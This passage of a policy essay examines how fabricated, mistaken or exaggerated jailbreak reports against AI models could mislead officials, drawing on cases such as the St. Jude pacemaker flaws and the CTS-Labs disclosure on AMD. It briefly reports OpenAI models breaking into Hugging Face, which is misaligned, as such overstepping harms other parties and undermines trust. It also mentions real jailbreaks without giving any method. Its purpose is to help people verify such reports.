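A developer can check its logs to detect a forged report or one that names the wrong model, and can compare the output with that of weaker models to detect exaggeration. No technical test can show that someone timed the report of a real jailbreak to influence policy. The developer has to fix the jailbreak anyway, and can ask later why the reporter left users exposed by waiting, for example, three weeks to report it.

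Fabricated and mistaken reports can look identical to outsiders, because they differ in what the reporter believed. For example, the disputed answers in Pliny the Liberator's screenshots may have come from the automatic switch to Opus 4.8 rather than forgery.

### How a claim could reach a decision

A false claim would first need a plausible demonstration. One is easy to produce for a jailbreak, because the evidence is often a screenshot and few officials can judge whether the instructions in it would work.

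A false claim would then need a trusted messenger. Officials are more likely to act on a call from a chief executive than on an anonymous post, and the chief executive may vouch for a finding without having tested it. Officials can also mistake several reports of one finding for several findings, as they may have done in June after calls from at least five other companies. Someone who fools one respected company might therefore appear to have the support of six.

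Public fear could add to the pressure. In July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. As Klonick describes it, the bill would make large developers report safety incidents and build a way to shut down their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The incident was real, and the sponsors had probably been working on the bill already, but a convincing fake could have given them the same opportunity to unveil it. Klonick also argues that AI rules will be hard to change once adopted, even if their disadvantages are obvious, so a policy based on a false claim could remain in force after the claim was corrected.

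Finally, officials would have to act before anyone checked the claim, and they have an incentive to do so. An official who waits for tests may get the blame for an attack if the report turns out to be true, while one who acts on a false report can say it was a reasonable precaution.

Most false claims would probably fail at one of these four stages. If, for illustration, a claim had a 30% chance of getting past each stage, it would have a 0.8% chance of getting past all four (0.3^4). But claims take almost no effort to make, and at those odds someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

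### Claims of hacked voter data in 2020

Meduza's *Russian Darkweb shares personal data of nearly every voter in Michigan* (2020) repeated a story from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Someone on a darknet forum had posted data on 7.6 million of Michigan's 7.8 million voters, along with another million people in four other states. Meduza, a news site, at first described the data as "hacked", but later apologised because the information appeared to be public already. According to CyberScoop's *No, Michigan voter data wasn't hacked by the Russians*, whoever advertised the data seems to have repackaged it. The journalists made an honest mistake, though the original advertisement may have been deceptive.

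The motive may have been money. Pressman (2020) reports in *FBI says hackers haven't stolen any U.S. voter data this year* that the State Department was offering cash for evidence of foreign interference, and that security experts thought some hackers might have tried to claim the reward with public data. This was speculation, but jailbreak bounties create a similar temptation.

Michigan's secretary of state denied the hack on 1 September, and the FBI and CISA said the same day that they had seen no cyberattacks that year on voter databases. A separate FBI and CISA notice, *False Claims of Hacked Voter Information Likely Intended to Cast Doubt*, explains that people can buy much US voter data legally, so possessing it doesn't prove that anyone broke in.

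A much more elaborate fabrication followed in October, and US prosecutors later charged two Iranians over it. The Justice Department's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign* alleges that the group downloaded information on more than 100,000 voters from one state's misconfigured system, then made a video that seemed to show someone hacking state websites and creating fraudulent absentee ballots. The voter records were real, but the group had staged the break-ins on its own server, and the ballot system couldn't be abused in the way the video implied. No court had tested these allegations when the charges were announced.

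The conspirators posed as volunteers for the Proud Boys, a far-right group. They sent the video to journalists, Republican members of Congress, White House advisers and people connected with Donald Trump's campaign, and claimed that the Democrats were planning to exploit the "serious security vulnerabilities" it showed. This is the closest documented match to the danger of a false jailbreak claim swaying policy, because the group took a staged technical demonstration directly to people with influence over policy. The Justice Department doesn't describe any official changing a decision because of the video.

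Someone could fake a jailbreak by mixing real and forged material. Suppose a person publishes nine genuine answers from Heron 3 about ordinary chemistry and a forged tenth about a nerve agent. An official who confirms the first two might trust the rest, so testers should check the most alarming item first.

The comparison has limits. Election officials could compare the Michigan data with public files, and the FBI could add its own view. With a jailbreak, usually only the developer has complete logs, and it also has the most to lose. People also agree much more on what counts as hacking a database than on what counts as a jailbreak.

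False claims of this kind have continued. In *Just So You Know* (2024), the FBI and CISA write that one of the most common tactics is to present voter records as evidence of a hack that never happened, and they advise people not to accept claims of intrusion "at face value".

### A fake ChatGPT breach and other covert campaigns

The nearest known case in AI is an invented data breach. From late 2025, a group of accounts on X claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls these claims "entirely false" and links them to a network that probably originated in China. The accounts were new, had few or no followers, and promoted posts from other accounts in that network. In one instance, accounts from this group and others in the network quoted the same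 unrelated post within hours of each other.

This is reasonable evidence of coordination, though it comes from OpenAI, the company the accounts were attacking. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. It found no sign that the breach claims had spread beyond X, or that any real account with a large following had repeated them.

OpenAI also banned a group of ChatGPT users who wrote posts about data centres raising Americans' electricity bills. They posed as Americans and linked to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Their posts didn't attract much attention either.

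In August, X reported a suspected Chinese operation of about 200,000 accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, points out that Elon Musk, who owns X, needs data centres for his AI businesses. She also cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, opposition that 200 accounts can hardly explain.

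Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, examined an analysis by Alethea, a company that tracks foreign influence campaigns. Alethea had collected material that foreign accounts translated or reposted. Most of it was accurate, including thermal images from the American broadcaster PBS and reporting by Reuters and the New York Times. Alethea had warned that the activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects, but it told Richards that it had not tried to measure the effect on American opinion.

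There is good evidence that people in China have tried to influence American debates about AI, but little sign that they succeeded, and none of these campaigns involved a jailbreak. This is conjecture, but a fake jailbreak could be more effective than a fake grievance about electricity bills because it would need to convince only a few officials. The lack of public engagement with past campaigns is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

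### St. Jude Medical and the short seller

On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec announced that hackers could attack heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Muddy Waters had sold the company's shares short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them (Fortune 2016). Both firms disclosed that they would profit if the price fell. Security researchers usually go to the manufacturer first, but the two firms had not. St. Jude's shares dropped by as much as 10% that day.

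The evidence looked weak. University of Michigan researchers showed that the error messages MedSec had presented as proof could appear without any security flaw. Their leader, Kevin Fu, compared the mistake to thinking hackers had taken over a computer when its keyboard was unplugged. But Fu called the report "inconclusive" rather than false (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). St. Jude said MedSec's research had used outdated software, and sued.

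MedSec's central claim turned out to be right. That autumn, lawyers for Muddy Waters arranged for outside experts to repeat the attack. One of them, the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes the work and discloses who paid for it in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. The experts modified a home monitoring unit, a model sold on eBay for under $30, and used it to send commands to an implantable defibrillator from several feet away, including commands that could make it deliver a shock. Setting up the attack took less than three hours.

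In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a Homeland Security team confirmed that the home monitor had vulnerabilities. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the Homeland Security team rated the problem 8.9 out of 10. St. Jude released a patch. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* records that the company had validated the flaw itself and that an outside firm had checked the patch. There were no known attacks on patients, and the FDA advised people to keep using the devices. Muddy Waters had predicted recalls, but none had happened by then. In August, *465,000 Pacemakers Recalled on Hacking Fears* (Morris, 2017) reported a voluntary recall over security flaws.

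St. Jude had also received a warning two years before the short seller appeared. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, St. Jude commissioned an outside security assessment in 2014 but failed to carry the findings accurately into its risk ratings. It rated the risks as acceptable even though the assessment had found that several were not under control. One of the problems was a universal code for unlocking the devices. Abbott later settled the case against Muddy Waters, according to Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017).

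Someone who judged the report by the motives behind it, or by its screenshots, would have dismissed a real danger to patients. Jailbreaks differ from this case mainly in being harder to confirm. Once the experts had the equipment, they could measure whether a shock had occurred, and nobody could argue that the shock was harmless because other companies' devices did the same. A regulator also had authority over the product and years of experience with it.

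### AMD and the price of nothing

In March 2018 the security company CTS-Labs announced 13 vulnerabilities in products from the chipmaker AMD, after giving AMD less than 24 hours' notice. The industry norm is at least 90 days, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018). Just over half an hour after the announcement, the investment firm Viceroy Research published an "obituary" claiming that AMD was worth $0.00 and would have to file for bankruptcy.

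Viceroy had bet against AMD's shares. Its founder told Motherboard that an anonymous source had sent the firm the CTS-Labs report the week before. There was no evidence that the two companies had worked together. CTS-Labs disclosed only that it "may have" a direct or indirect economic interest in the companies it wrote about.

The flaws were real. Trail of Bits, a security company that CTS-Labs had paid to check them, confirmed in its *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) that the demonstration code worked. But an attacker needed administrator access to the computer first, and Trail of Bits saw "no immediate risk of exploitation" for most users. It had also advised CTS-Labs to disclose the flaws through a coordinating body like CERT/CC.

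Eight days after receiving the report, AMD confirmed the problems and promised fixes within weeks, with no loss of performance (Cutress, 2018, *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*). CTS-Labs replied that AMD was playing down the flaws and that some fixes would take months. Both companies had an interest in how serious the flaws appeared. Viceroy's prediction was absurd, and investors largely ignored it. By the time Motherboard published its article, AMD's shares had slipped from $11.51 to $11.40.

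The CTS-Labs case resembles a jailbreak dispute more closely than the St. Jude case does, because everyone soon agreed that the flaws existed and argued about their severity. Checking only whether the demonstration worked would have validated the CTS-Labs report without correcting Viceroy's conclusion. But thousands of investors could weigh the claim and bet against it, whereas a government order may depend on a handful of people who have all heard the same summary.

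### Who could gain

Many people could benefit from making a misleading jailbreak claim, but there is little evidence that they do.

| Who | Possible gain | What is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | A rival country's developers slow down, or its defenders lose a useful model | Covert posts about AI and a fake ChatGPT breach, probably from China; no known jailbreak claim |
| Competitors | Customers of a suspended model need a replacement | No known case |
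| Short sellers | The developer's shares fall | Bets against St. Jude and AMD; none known over a jailbreak |
| Campaigners for regulation | A frightening example supports their case | Appeals to real incidents; no known fabrication |
| Opponents of regulation or local limits | Critics look like foreign agents or alarmists | One investor's accusation against protesters, since withdrawn |
| Officials | A threat justifies using or extending their powers | A bill unveiled the day after a real incident; no known fabrication |
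| Developers who overstate | Their models look powerful, or new rules burden their rivals | Promotional language about real incidents; intent disputed |
| Developers who understate | They avoid a shutdown, lawsuits and bad press | St. Jude's faulty risk ratings; for AI, mainly an incentive |

A short seller may make little money from a jailbreak claim alone. Adrian Sanabria, a security researcher, told Motherboard that vulnerabilities alone rarely move share prices much. Intel's shares fell 9% in a week after researchers revealed serious flaws in its processors in 2018, but recovered within another two weeks. A government order to shut down a model could do more lasting damage, so a short seller who could provoke one might make far more. This is conjecture, and the tactic would work only against a publicly traded developer or a publicly traded company with a large stake in one.

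Choosing the most persuasive argument is ordinary politics and differs from fabricating an incident. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticises groups for surveying people to find out which fears turn them against AI. According to the letter, a British study found that warnings about extinction had largely failed to persuade people, while warnings about warfare and the environment worked better. The letter also accuses big AI companies of exaggerating dangers to block free competitors, but it doesn't identify a fabricated incident. After the Hugging Face breach, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Miotti was using a real event, not an invented one, to support a position the group already held.

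Almost everyone in a dispute as large as the one over Fable 5 has a motive, including the people who check the claims, so looking for a neutral party cannot replace testing the claims.

### What a positive test means

Even a good test can mislead when serious jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 claims of severe jailbreaks and 5% of them are true. A tester passes 90% of the true claims and mistakenly passes 5% of the false ones. (These figures are invented.)

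| Stage | True claims left | False claims left | Chance that a remaining claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one pass | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| After a second, independent pass | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% |

In this example, a severe jailbreak that one expert has confirmed has no better than an even chance of being real, though an official who hears of the confirmation may assume it is almost certainly real. A second test greatly improves those odds only if the second tester makes different mistakes. If both testers use the same AI judge, the second might also confirm half of the false claims that the first confirmed, leaving about 24. The chance that a claim confirmed by both was true would then be 63%, rather than the 94% expected if their mistakes were independent.

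An attacker can also lower the odds that a passing claim is true. Suppose a hostile group submits 4,000 more false claims, which AI tools now make easy. True claims are then 1% of the total, and a claim that passes once has only a 15% chance of being true. A claim that passes twice has a 77% chance. These figures assume the new false claims are no more likely to pass than the old ones, but a skilled forger would design them to pass.

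But the first test also wrongly rejects five of the 50 severe jailbreaks, and requiring claims to pass two tests raises that to nine or ten, nearly a fifth. The number of passes required should therefore depend on the action that would follow. One pass is enough for a temporary filter or an unconfirmed notice to government testers, because both are easy to reverse. Suspending a model should normally require two, unless an attack is already under way.

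### Which defences work

Reproducing the jailbreak before acting is the best protection against fabrication, because a jailbreak faked in a screenshot won't work when testers try it. It protects less against exaggeration, as AMD's case shows, unless testers also compare the result with what weaker models can do. Reproduction also takes time, which is a good reason to have testers ready before a claim arrives.

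Reporters should declare their interests specifically enough to be useful. Muddy Waters and MedSec disclosed their arrangement, so readers knew what bias to look for. CTS-Labs wrote that it "may have" an interest, which could describe almost anyone. A reporter should say who paid for the work, whether they hold or have bet against any affected company's shares, and whether they are campaigning for a particular law. Developers, outside experts and officials should answer the same questions, since they also influence the outcome.

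Independent testers can be paid. CTS-Labs paid Trail of Bits its standard rates, and Trail of Bits still published a conclusion that weakened the case for alarm. AMD then cited that conclusion in its own defence. It helped that Trail of Bits disclosed the payment and described what it had and hadn't examined. For a claim that might lead to a shutdown, it would be sensible for the reporter and a government institute to each choose a tester, and for the developer to supply access and logs. If the testers disagree, officials at least know which question is still open.

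Penalties for fraud should play only a small role. The most serious charge in the Iranian case carries up to ten years in prison, which has little effect if the accused stay in Iran. Many honest researchers are within reach of the courts, and a broad penalty would frighten them more than it would frighten a foreign intelligence service. St. Jude's lawsuit, which Green describes as a defamation case, concerned a report whose central claim later held up. Penalties should therefore apply only to people who knowingly forge evidence. An honest mistake, an overestimate of severity or a result that others can't reproduce should never be enough to justify one.

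An early public explanation can help before a rumour becomes widely believed. In 2020 the FBI, CISA and Michigan told people that much voter data is public, a simple fact they could check. It isn't known how many people this persuaded. The statement about cyberattacks also soon became outdated because, according to prosecutors, the Iranian group stole voter records from a state website that September or October. An early denial should be dated and cover only what officials have checked. "We have found no sign of this in our logs up to noon today" is much safer than "our model has not been jailbroken".

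### When a true report looks like manipulation

Developers who expect false claims may start to suspect genuine reports too. This can do as much harm as believing a false report, because a severe jailbreak stays unfixed while the developer investigates the person who reported it.

In 2026 Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned data centre in Utah, said there was "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers of local protests were proxies for the Chinese government. He later admitted he had no evidence, and he faces a defamation lawsuit. Richards observes that "once tied to foreign influence, dissent becomes easier to dismiss". A researcher's genuine jailbreak finding could be dismissed in the same way. If Chinese accounts repost it, the developer can truthfully say that a foreign network is promoting it, and readers may conclude that the finding is false.

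Developers also have their own reasons to doubt jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report of a chemical weapons jailbreak. In June, a source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed Amazon's finding as isolated. Anthropic's later tests support its view of the finding, so the dismissal may have been justified.

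People who find a jailbreak and expect to be accused or sued for reporting it may stay silent, publish it without warning, or sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may turn to the black market. They also present a researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what happens when companies make legal threats or break promises made in good faith.

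A developer's statistics may not show the damage. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, suppose the developer threatens to prosecute anyone whose report turns out to be false, and this deters half of the false claims and a fifth of the true ones. The developer now receives 475 false claims and 40 true ones, so it never hears about ten severe jailbreaks. The policy still looks like a success, because the chance that a claim is true after passing one test has risen from 49% to 60%.

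A developer can reduce this danger by investigating the jailbreak and its source separately. One team tests the jailbreak without being told who is promoting it, while another looks into the reporter or the accounts spreading the claim. The first team shouldn't wait for the second, because even a foreign intelligence service can find a real jailbreak, and the fix is the same whoever found it.

The developer should also have evidence before calling a report manipulation. If it can't reproduce a jailbreak, it can say so and keep the file open in case new details arrive. To say that the reporter forged the evidence, it needs support such as logs showing that the account never received the answer in the screenshot. A rejected reporter should get the reason in writing and be able to appeal to an outside expert. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer's leaders should have to approve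 any decision to overrule that expert, and that the company should publish how often this happens. The company could also publish how many rejected reports later proved correct, which would give staff a reason to recheck the ones they dismissed most quickly.
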